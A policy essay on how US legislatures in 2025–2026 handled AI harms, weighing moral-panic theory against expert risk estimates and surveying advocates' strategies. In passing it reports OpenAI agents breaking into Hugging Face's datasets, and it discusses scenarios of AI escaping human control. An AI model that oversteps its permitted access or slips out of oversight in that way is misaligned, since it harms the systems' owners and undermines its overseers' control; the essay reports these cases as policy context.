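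Chatbot laws can also cover far more companies. They can apply to any business with a conversational product, while the frontier laws place most of their duties on a few developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A short statute can therefore cover most of the catastrophic risk, unless Newsom was right that smaller models may be just as dangerous.

The most important omission is how far a single law reaches. Deepfake statutes work mainly state by state, because a prosecutor in Ohio can't charge someone under Virginia's law. But no company trains a separate frontier model for each state, so a safety rule in California changes what the developers it covers do everywhere. Engine reports that OpenAI called the Illinois bill a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. A fourth copy of California's frontier law would therefore add very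 little, even though a fortieth state would still protect its residents by passing a deepfake law. A Nebraska legislator who worries about catastrophic risk might sensibly leave it to California and work on something else.

Congress is a better place to compare priorities, because every federal law covers the whole country. By early December 2026 it had passed one law on sexual deepfakes, none on companion chatbots and none on frontier models. The House had passed a child safety package, but otherwise chatbot bills had got no further than catastrophic risk bills, despite vivid stories about teenagers. Alarm about extinction didn't help the catastrophic risk bills much either. In September, when that alarm was high, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

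Counts of statutes also exclude what officials do under existing powers. For example, no count includes the export directive on Anthropic's models, which was among the strictest American measures on AI in 2026.

### Present harms, ready templates and a presidential order

Legislators may act on deepfakes and chatbots simply because people are already being hurt. Even without news coverage, a lawmaker reading surveys and court filings would have good reason to start with deepfakes. On catastrophic risk, the same lawmaker would have found mostly forecasts until the incidents of 2026. This explains much of the pattern without a theory of panic. If it is right, other harms that are already happening would also tend to get regulated.

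A second explanation, that vivid harms come with laws to copy, fits deepfakes better than chatbots. States could add deepfakes to their existing laws on intimate images. For chatbots, California signed its frontier law and its companion chatbot law two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, and New York's legislature had passed one of each earlier that year, so other states had two templates for each subject at the start of 2026. Fourteen used the chatbot templates, according to Brennen, while only Illinois adopted a frontier template in full and Connecticut took just the whistleblower protections. A shortage of templates can't explain that difference, though the frontier laws' national reach may explain some of it.

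The third explanation is President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws. The order set up the task force to challenge these laws in court and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". But it also said the federal government should not preempt certain kinds of state law, including those on child safety and data centre infrastructure. The White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Cautious legislators therefore had a reason to write laws about children and chatbots rather than frontier models.

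Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards those subjects. By Brennen's count, only two states, both under Democratic control, passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. In 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican states did. But the order can't explain how the pattern began, because deepfakes already dominated the laws of 2025.

States with more broadband funding at stake did not clearly hold back either. States that had passed an AI law by July had an average of $742 million in funding, against $921 million for those that had not. That gap could suggest deterrence, but Brennen calculates that moving California alone into the first group would reverse it, to $874 million against $780 million. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the federal push for a moratorium on state AI laws even backfired by spurring Democratic states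 to act, and gives New York's frontier law as an example.

The exceptions also depend partly on how vivid the harm is. Officials presumably exempted child safety because few politicians want to be seen siding with a chatbot company against a bereaved parent.

### Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that helps decide who gets a job, a flat, a loan or medical care treats some groups unfairly. Companies already use such software, so if lawmakers simply put present harms ahead of future ones, we would expect them to have regulated algorithmic discrimination before catastrophic risk.

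For a while, US states seemed ready to pass broad laws against AI discrimination. Colorado passed one in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the effects of high-risk systems and run a programme to manage the risks. Legislators elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues report that all of them failed. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado delayed its law and then faced a federal lawsuit, which the US Justice Department joined. A court paused enforcement before the law took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law built around notice and disclosure, which only the attorney general can enforce. Brennen describes the year as a "near total collapse" for broad protection against AI discrimination, though New York's senate did pass a bill based on Colorado's original law and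 sent it to the other chamber.

People turned down for a job because of a biased program usually don't know that the program was the reason. The harm becomes visible when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and that comparison gives campaigners little vivid evidence to show a committee. Derek Mobley, the best-known plaintiff in the field, sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred rejections, but even he had to infer that its software had screened him out.

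The bill had other problems besides poor visibility. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the retreat to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes, which made anything about discrimination a partisan subject. Gluck and colleagues describe industry groups warning that such laws would copy the European Union. A broad discrimination law also attracts unusually many opponents, because it places duties on employers, banks, landlords and hospitals as well as software companies.

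Narrower laws on automated decisions did much better. States including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington passed at least six laws in the first half of 2026 restricting health insurers' use of AI. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill, passed by California's legislature, that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. A patient denied an operation by an insurer's software, or a worker fired by a program, is much easier to picture than a statistical disparity. But these laws also burden fewer companies, so their success doesn't show whether that or the vividness of the harm mattered more.

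### Data centres

For about fifteen years, state laws on data centres did little except grant tax breaks. Bernard found that as late as the summer of 2025, about a third of data centre bills created or increased incentives. In the next set of 473 bills, 11 per cent did so, and almost nine in ten addressed problems that data centres cause or proposed studying those problems. Of the 47 measures that passed, 16 imposed new rules and nine cut existing incentives.

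The data centre laws mostly concern electricity bills, water and tax. Oklahoma acted to make big electricity users repay what utilities spend on serving them, Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water, and Washington removed a tax exemption. Legislatures in Maine and New York went further and passed moratoriums, although Maine's governor vetoed that state's. Hardly any state bills mention what the data centres' computers are for, even though Bernard notes that dislike of AI motivates some of the protesters. At least 13 of the 43 data centre bills in Congress have AI in the title, but none of the 43 had become law.

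Data centre companies are rich and well connected, so these laws suggest that lobbying doesn't settle everything. The presidential order helped by leaving room for state rules, and the White House promoted a voluntary pledge to protect electricity customers, which made it easier for Republicans to support limits. Voters cared as well. In an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, although the question didn't separate the two.

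A higher electricity bill doesn't fit the usual idea of a vivid harm. It costs each household a little, it has no tragic victim, and economists argue about how much of the increase data centres cause. But people get a bill every month and can blame an enormous data centre for the increase.

### Vivid against diffuse, or narrow against broad?

| Harm | Already happening? | What people can see | Who must comply | State laws |
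|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Victims and culprits | Mostly the people who make or share them | Most of the 67 deepfake laws of 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | Yes, extent unknown | Victims and conversations | Chatbot companies | 14 in the first half of 2026 |
| Data centre burdens | Yes | A building and a bill | Data centre owners and utilities | 28 in the first half of 2026 |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Very little | Thousands of businesses of many kinds | Colorado's broad law, replaced before it took effect |
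| Catastrophic risk | Not on that scale | Scenarios and some incidents | A few large developers | Three |

A division between vivid and diffuse harms fits the table better than one between present and future harms, as long as "vivid" includes a visible culprit as well as a victim. If the important division were between present and future harms, discrimination laws would be ahead of frontier laws. Instead, Colorado gave up its broad discrimination law in May 2026, and Illinois adopted the country's strictest frontier law two months later.

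Catastrophic risk is hard to place on that scale. It has no victims, but almost anyone can picture a runaway machine or an engineered plague, while disparate rates of loan approval are harder to picture. That may be one reason laws on catastrophic risk have done better than laws on discrimination. Another possible reason, based on the fourth column of the table, is that frontier laws give only a few companies reason to object, and some of those companies supported them.

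Laws on algorithmic pricing give some support to the idea that narrow bills pass because they burden fewer businesses. When a store or website uses AI to charge some customers a bit more, the harm is diffuse and no single victim stands out, yet Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska both limited the practice in 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes the same preference for narrow laws across the country, with broad bills becoming rare and states writing targeted rules for a widening range of separate harms. Vividness probably helps a bill get written and noticed, but after that, the number of businesses it burdens may matter at least as much. Five examples are too few to separate the two effects.

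### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of AI companies think the bias runs the other way, and that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price disputes, made this argument and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the charge out step by step. Critics say that talk of extinction has four effects:

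1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies frame the public debate around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument also depends on the premise that these effects would distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better, and point out that executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction. They answer the fourth claim with the example of California in 2024, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also argue that attention is not always fixed, since a frightening long-term risk can make people more interested in regulating AI generally.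 They accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. His affiliation is relevant, but the argument is careful and readers can check its examples. A larger weakness is that the examples are out of date. Since 2024, three states have passed laws on frontier AI while broad laws on AI discrimination have collapsed, as the critics would have predicted. In Connecticut, two attempts at a broad law on high-risk AI failed before legislators passed a bill in 2026 that combined protections for frontier AI whistleblowers with rules on chatbots and children.

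The timing doesn't support the critics, though. The dozens of discrimination bills failed in 2025, when hardly any state was working on frontier models, and the bills' opponents talked about costs to business and about Europe. If another AI subject took up the time that discrimination bills needed, it was more likely chatbots, which had more than 100 bills in 2026. In Washington, present harms have sometimes displaced future ones, as when Ted Cruz dropped a committee session on AI to focus on child safety.

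Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that all groups would read the same style of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

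Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones.

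One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

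The experiments can't show that for legislatures. A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten without having to choose between them, but a legislature has a small staff and limited committee days before its session ends, so members who care about both discrimination and extinction may still have to drop one bill. Legislators also hear from donors, lobbyists and organised campaigners, and five headlines won't change those groups' priorities. The participants also answered straight after reading, whereas the critics are worried about the effects of years of coverage.

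A better test would track how legislatures use their time. Researchers could measure the hearings, staff hours and amendments devoted to present harms before and after a state considered a frontier bill, and compare the change with that in similar states that never had one. A simple comparison between states wouldn't be enough, as California shows. It has debated catastrophic risk for longer than any other state and has also passed many laws on present harms, but it legislates a lot on almost everything.

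Crowding out could also happen through federal preemption, regardless of how much attention each risk gets. Several proposals in Congress have offered federal rules for frontier models in exchange for preemption of state law. If the preemption clause were broad enough, a law meant to prevent a catastrophe could override state protections against everyday harms, even if every legislator who voted for it cared about both.

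## Whether fear of AI catastrophe is itself a moral panic

Some critics who call the fear of an AI catastrophe a moral panic mean that new technologies always frighten people and that this fear will pass as earlier ones did. Others, most of them hostile to the AI industry, mean that companies spread the fear because it makes their products look powerful and helps them shape the rules.

### The case that it has all happened before

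In May 2023 Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, described a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. At first only inventors and specialists know about a technology, and few people fear it. Then campaigners, threatened industries and journalists raise the alarm, and politicians repeat it. In the third stage, fears subside as people use the technology and find it useful. Finally the public moves on, and campaigners turn to newer concerns. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 1920s American newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro placed AI that generates text and images in the second stage, before the peak, and advised lawmakers to pause any law aimed at it until the final stage.

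Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the phrase "moral panic". *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that, just before the Bletchley summit, Clegg recalled earlier panics over video games, radio and the bicycle. He said AI's detractors were trying to outdo each other with outlandish theories, and pointed out that forecasters had once expected truck drivers to disappear by then.

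In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, objects more narrowly to "threat inflation", which means creating more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. One example is calling social media an "existential" threat, a word he would keep for threats to humanity's survival. He doesn't deny that such threats exist. A 2020 post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog he has long written for, says that some may be legitimate, deserve more attention and need binding law. He mainly opposes the remedies, because he expects many countries to reject a global ban and thinks blocking useful technology could create other dangers.

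In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) list signs of panic in an article, such as religious language about godlike machines, references to *The Terminator*, and demands for drastic action that ignore its drawbacks. They accept that a technology can attract this kind of writing and still pose real threats.

Other writers apply the label more loosely. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complains of "relentless" catastrophic language and mentions two resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, had warned that the world was in peril. But Zoe Hitzig had left OpenAI over a non-catastrophic risk, that advertising in ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

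Past overreactions can't tell us how likely a new alarm is to be justified, and the alarm about AI catastrophe also has unusual leaders. Grady and Castro trace tech panics to snobbish elites, industries with something to lose, professional critics and the press. Monks resented the printing press, for instance, and a musicians' union fought recorded music. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio don't fit that description, because they did much of the research that today's systems depend on.

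### Concern, hostility and consensus

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria offer a more exact test than a resemblance to jazz.

Public concern about AI is high in the United States. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Those answers cover jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent said AI could threaten the future of humanity. The 2026 *Politico* poll found a similar share, although it asked a different question. Such polls don't show how often people think about the danger, because the question itself brings it to mind.

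Hostility exists too, but people direct it at companies, executives, data centres, China or the "doomers" themselves. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. In the extinction scenario the culprit would be a machine that nobody has built yet, which is an unusual target for hostility.

Ordinary voters come fairly close to a consensus that AI could threaten humankind. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 per cent of 2020 Trump voters and 60 per cent of Biden voters agreed that it could. But Cohen expects most elite and influential groups to share the alarm in a moral panic too, and they don't. In September 2026 the president and the senators negotiating a safety bill disagreed about the threat.

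### How much fear would be proportionate

The charge of moral panic depends most on disproportionality, which Waddington (1986) criticized in *Mugging as a moral panic*. Stuart Hall and his colleagues had argued that street crime in Britain was not getting dramatically worse. Waddington replied that they had confused the rate of increase with its size. If robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100, the second rise is smaller as a percentage but adds more victims. Waddington's more serious objection was that Hall and his colleagues had no criterion for how much concern would have been right, and without one nobody can tell a moral panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem.

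Goode answers that observers can look for signs of disproportion, including false atrocity stories, overheated language, rare outcomes that reporters treat as typical, and proposals to suspend ordinary rights. He tests this on the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. One state official called LSD a greater threat than the Vietnam War, and *Science* published a shoddy study linking it to chromosome damage. A careful refutation later got much less attention. Goode also points out that his critics contradict themselves when they say that nobody can measure disproportion and then call the reaction to LSD proportionate.

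Some of these clues appear in the AI debate. In 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The colonel who told the story then explained it was a thought experiment. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These examples show that some people have talked about AI in a panicky way, but not that the danger is small. Goode could compare LSD with alcohol, which did plenty of visible harm and caused far less outrage. Because an AI catastrophe has not happened, the fear of one can only be compared with expert estimates.

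Those estimates differ widely. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, while LeCun has dismissed the fear as ridiculous.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording clearly affected the answers. The response rate was also low, at about 15 per cent.

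The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade each other. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard by then. Their underestimate of AI's progress makes their extinction figure less reassuring, though it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger too.

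Even a 0.38 per cent chance of losing eight billion people equals about 30 million expected deaths. That would easily justify making a few rich companies publish their safety plans, but it would not settle whether to bomb a data centre. For a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and no available test can show which probability is right. People can reasonably call a particular demand disproportionate if it would do great harm itself, but nobody has the evidence to call the fear as a whole disproportionate.

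### A risk more than a panic

In 2001 Sheldon Ungar argued that nuclear and environmental fears follow a different pattern from moral panics. As Critcher (2008) summarises it in *Moral Panic Analysis*, moral panics are local, authorities often steer them, and a remedy seems available, such as more police at the seaside, whereas the newer anxieties are global, often start from below and have no definitive solution.

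Fear of AI fits Ungar's pattern on most points. A model trained in California could do damage anywhere, specialists don't agree on how to keep a much more capable one under control, and people blame one another much as in his comparison with roulette. The main exception is that scientists and executives, rather than frightened residents, did most to start the alarm.

Nuclear fear is probably a better precedent for fear of AI than the fear of comics. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces part of the clamour over AI to post-war films such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and *Godzilla*, and argues that their theme of uncontrolled science still shapes thinking in unhelpful ways. But the bombs behind those films were real. American alarm about them fell after the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and revived in the early 1980s, while the number of warheads in the world roughly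 doubled over those two decades or so. Anyone who judged the danger by the level of public fear would have got the trend wrong for most of that time.

Not everyone accepts Ungar's division. According to Critcher, the sociologist Sean Hier replied that the two kinds of fear are more alike than Ungar suggests, and Amanda Rohloff has used moral panic theory to study climate change. The political scientist Daniel Béland is closer to Ungar. He argues that the concept of moral panic fits only a limited range of episodes of collective insecurity.

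Fear of AI has a moral side that fear of asteroids lacks, because people are choosing to build AI. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a February 2026 headline in which a leading researcher accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette". If most people came to see AI development that way, the fear would move closer to Cohen's idea of a moral panic, whatever the true odds of catastrophe.

### Whether the alarm faded

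Grady and Castro expected fear of AI to peak and then fall as people became familiar with the technology. Over the next two years, ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users, but Pew's measure of concern fell by only two points.

Officials became less alarmed for a while. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and at a summit in Paris the next month Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Critcher says moral panics can end when newer problems emerge, a law seems to settle the matter, the symptoms decline, or counterclaims discredit whoever raised the alarm. In early 2025 there were plenty of counterclaims, but no American law on frontier models, and the models kept getting more capable.

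The alarm returned in 2026. In May, a month after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Frazier (2026) wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* that the policy debate had undergone a "sea change" within days. The rush in Congress followed in September. The renewed alarm rested on more than new headlines. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's datasets killed nobody, but they came closer to the feared scenario than anything in 2023, when Grady and Castro wrote that ChatGPT was only parroting existing text.

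The cycle has no timetable, so it fits almost any course of events, and a legislator cannot tell when to stop waiting. Those who believe in it may be right that 2026 is the real peak and the decline is still to come. Grady and Castro's advice would so far have ruled out all the state laws on frontier models and companion chatbots. They also admit that some past fears did not come true because society and markets adapted to reduce the risks. Laws were sometimes part of that adaptation, as with elevators.

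### What companies gain from fear

Cohen observed that when experts disagree about a risk, people often shift their attention from the danger to the character of whoever is making claims about it. Critics of AI companies have frequently done this.

Luccioni and LaCroix describe an "inverted" moral panic. In the usual kind, campaigners and officials raise the alarm about people with little power. In this one, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, chief executives, chief scientists and investors raise the alarm about a fictional, all-powerful version of their own product. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power. The same executives then ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build it before China does. Licences and computing thresholds could also keep out smaller competitors, depending on how legislators design them.

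Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the opposite, playing up future dangers so that present ones look small. The main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed, then praised the companies' voluntary rules. Months later, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the companies saw that warnings about the future worked and kept using them than that they conspired.

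Some of AI's defenders share this suspicion. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says some companies spread alarm to promote their technology or gain control over the rules meant to restrain them.

The argument combines three claims: that AI companies voice the fear, that they gain by it, and that the fear is false.

Some AI companies do voice fear of catastrophe, as the 2023 statement on extinction showed. But Meta played the danger down, and Clegg called the language models of the time "quite stupid". The fear is also older than the products it supposedly advertises. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Kayser-Bril says that American government documents from around 2016 did not list societal collapse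 among AI's risks. Yet a White House report from October 2016 described machines escaping human control and, at worst, causing human extinction, though it concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy.

It is harder to say how much companies gain. The publicity may well attract investors, but the companies' lobbying is hard to explain if their aim is favourable regulation. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that an agency license powerful models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047. In 2025 a political group whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first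 target. The state laws that did pass exempt smaller developers from most requirements, so they do little to shut out competitors.

This lobbying is good evidence against the idea that companies talk about extinction to get strict licensing. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument, because a company could gain prestige from a vague danger, make voluntary promises about it, and still fight every specific bill. Companies also back some bills, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Illinois. Europe's record is mixed too. After the warnings of 2023, legislators added duties for the largest models to the AI Act, which did not favor those models' developers. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, while leaving the main duties for the largest models in place. Its stated reason was that technical standards were not ready.

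Even if companies gained enormously from fear of AI catastrophe, the fear could still be justified. The FDA gained new powers from the alarm over elixir sulfanilamide, which really was poisonous. A company's interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain rather than take its word for the danger. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that large companies wanted to suppress competition from freely available models, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely. His departure suggests he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

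Luccioni and LaCroix therefore need separate evidence that the companies exaggerate what AI can do. One study they cite found that programmers using AI tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks. But it tested tools from early 2025, so it provides very little evidence about what AI could do by late 2026.

### Threats that get too little alarm

Cohen also wrote about the opposite mistake, noting in 2002 that people can deny, ignore or play down some very serious events, even genocide. In *States of Denial* (2001), he had distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, people say the event isn't happening. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but call them something more harmless. In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their seriousness but not that anyone has to act.

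Possible examples are easy to find in the AI debate. Clegg said that language models were far from able to act autonomously. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary security failure. Others accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic and conclude that America must build it first. Cohen also found that the Stephen Lawrence case lacked a suitable victim and a suitable enemy, and an AI catastrophe lacks both too. On his account, such a danger could be severe and still provoke little reaction.

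But the term "denial" has the same problem Waddington found in "moral panic": anyone who uses it must know roughly how serious the threat is. Cohen could speak of denying genocide because survivors, graves and documents had established what happened. Clegg's description, however, was defensible for the models of 2023, and OpenAI's security may well have failed.

At the end of his 2002 introduction, Cohen suggested that people might deliberately recreate the conditions of the mods and rockers panic, including the exaggeration, to overcome indifference to human cruelty and suffering. Investigators could check such exaggeration against what had happened. Anyone who tried the same with AI catastrophe would be exaggerating a danger whose size nobody knows.

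## What safety advocates can do with public alarm

Safety advocates can use public alarm without exaggerating the danger of AI. Those who want rules on catastrophic risk have tried four strategies: joining campaigns about vivid harms, drafting bills in advance and waiting for an incident, working quietly through experts and officials, and raising enough alarm to win a pause or a ban. Most of the frontier AI laws so far resulted partly from the second and third strategies. No country had banned the development of more powerful AI by early December 2026.

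### Joining a campaign about children

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, launched an $8 million advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the ads. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and "first dates that shaped us". The other praises the hands that built America. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death, endorsed the campaign and complained in the institute's announcement of the technology's "predatory behavior". Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reports that the institute spent $1.2 million in the state to persuade legislators that they were running out of time.

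The case for talking about families rather than extinction is that most people worry about other things first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Talking about families also attracts allies who agree on little else. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how about 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, union representatives, and supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. In March the institute published the resulting short declaration of shared principles.

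Legislators pass far more laws on chatbots than on frontier models, so advocates who join a chatbot campaign will probably share in some success. It is less clear that joining brings a frontier law closer. None of the five states had passed one by December, although the ads had been running for less than a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI. That gives the institute contacts it might not have made by talking about extinction.

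Even a sympathetic cause can fail to produce a law. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes a 2024 Senate hearing where parents held up photographs of their dead children and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stood and apologised to them. The Kids Online Safety Act then passed the Senate overwhelmingly but failed in the House.

A stronger partner can also take over a joint campaign. Common Sense Media (2026) merged its California ballot measure with OpenAI's and called the result the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. Two months later, EPIC and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected OpenAI more than children and limited families' ability to sue. A group that joins such a campaign mainly because of catastrophic risk would have even less say over the terms.

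### Having a bill ready

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator whose strict chatbot bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, had another bill, AB 1405, which set rules for people who audit AI systems. It passed the state assembly in June 2025 but stalled in a senate committee that August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Hugging Face incident followed in July 2026. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI called such break-ins by its agents a "warning shot", and links them to policymakers' growing wish for outside checks. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

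Newsom signed SB 813, on independent assessments of AI, the same day. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that people had learned of real threats to humanity "just this week". But the legislature had finished voting by 31 August, so that week's news could have influenced only the governor. The July incident could have influenced the votes. Nobody can say whether AB 1405 would have passed without that incident, but legislators could not have written such a bill from scratch in the few weeks left after it.

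Advocates can also reuse a defeated bill. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored both the vetoed SB 1047 and SB 53, which The Hill describes as SB 1047's successor. Scott Wiener and his allies already knew which provisions had drawn the most opposition, and they dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

A bill can be weakened considerably while it waits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version of that bill would have required auditors to register from January 2027 and barred them from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law delays registration until 2029 and bars auditors from seeking such a job only during the audit. The right incident may also never happen. A different one may tempt advocates to present their bill as the answer to a problem it doesn't address, as happened with aviation security after the TWA crash.

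### Working through experts and officials

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its approach depends on officials settling many details when the public isn't watching, often with nobody to ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a wider pipeline of people concerned about AI safety who found work in AI companies, universities and government.

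The quiet strategy has often gotten ideas into law in a mild form. Many of the frontier laws' requirements began with a small circle of experts. McNerney's office says SB 813 enacts a main recommendation of the panel that Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto, but its assessments are voluntary. OpenAI supported both SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for creating California-specific rules before national and international standards were ready.

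Quiet influence looks bad when somebody uncovers it. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in important congressional offices through Horizon, and critics suspected a billionaire of buying policy. An essay in the magazine *New Humanist* raises a related problem with the British and American AI safety institutes. Governments set them up without an act of Parliament or Congress, and people have complained that the institutes don't explain why they study some risks and not others. The next government can also easily undo what officials arranged among themselves, as Trump did with Biden's order, and few voters will object to losing a rule they never heard of.

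### Raising alarm to win a ban

The Future of Life Institute has also tried the opposite approach. In October 2025, four months before its ads about children, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. In an early count, the Center for AI Safety found more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. According to Combs, the signatories also include the conservative activist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

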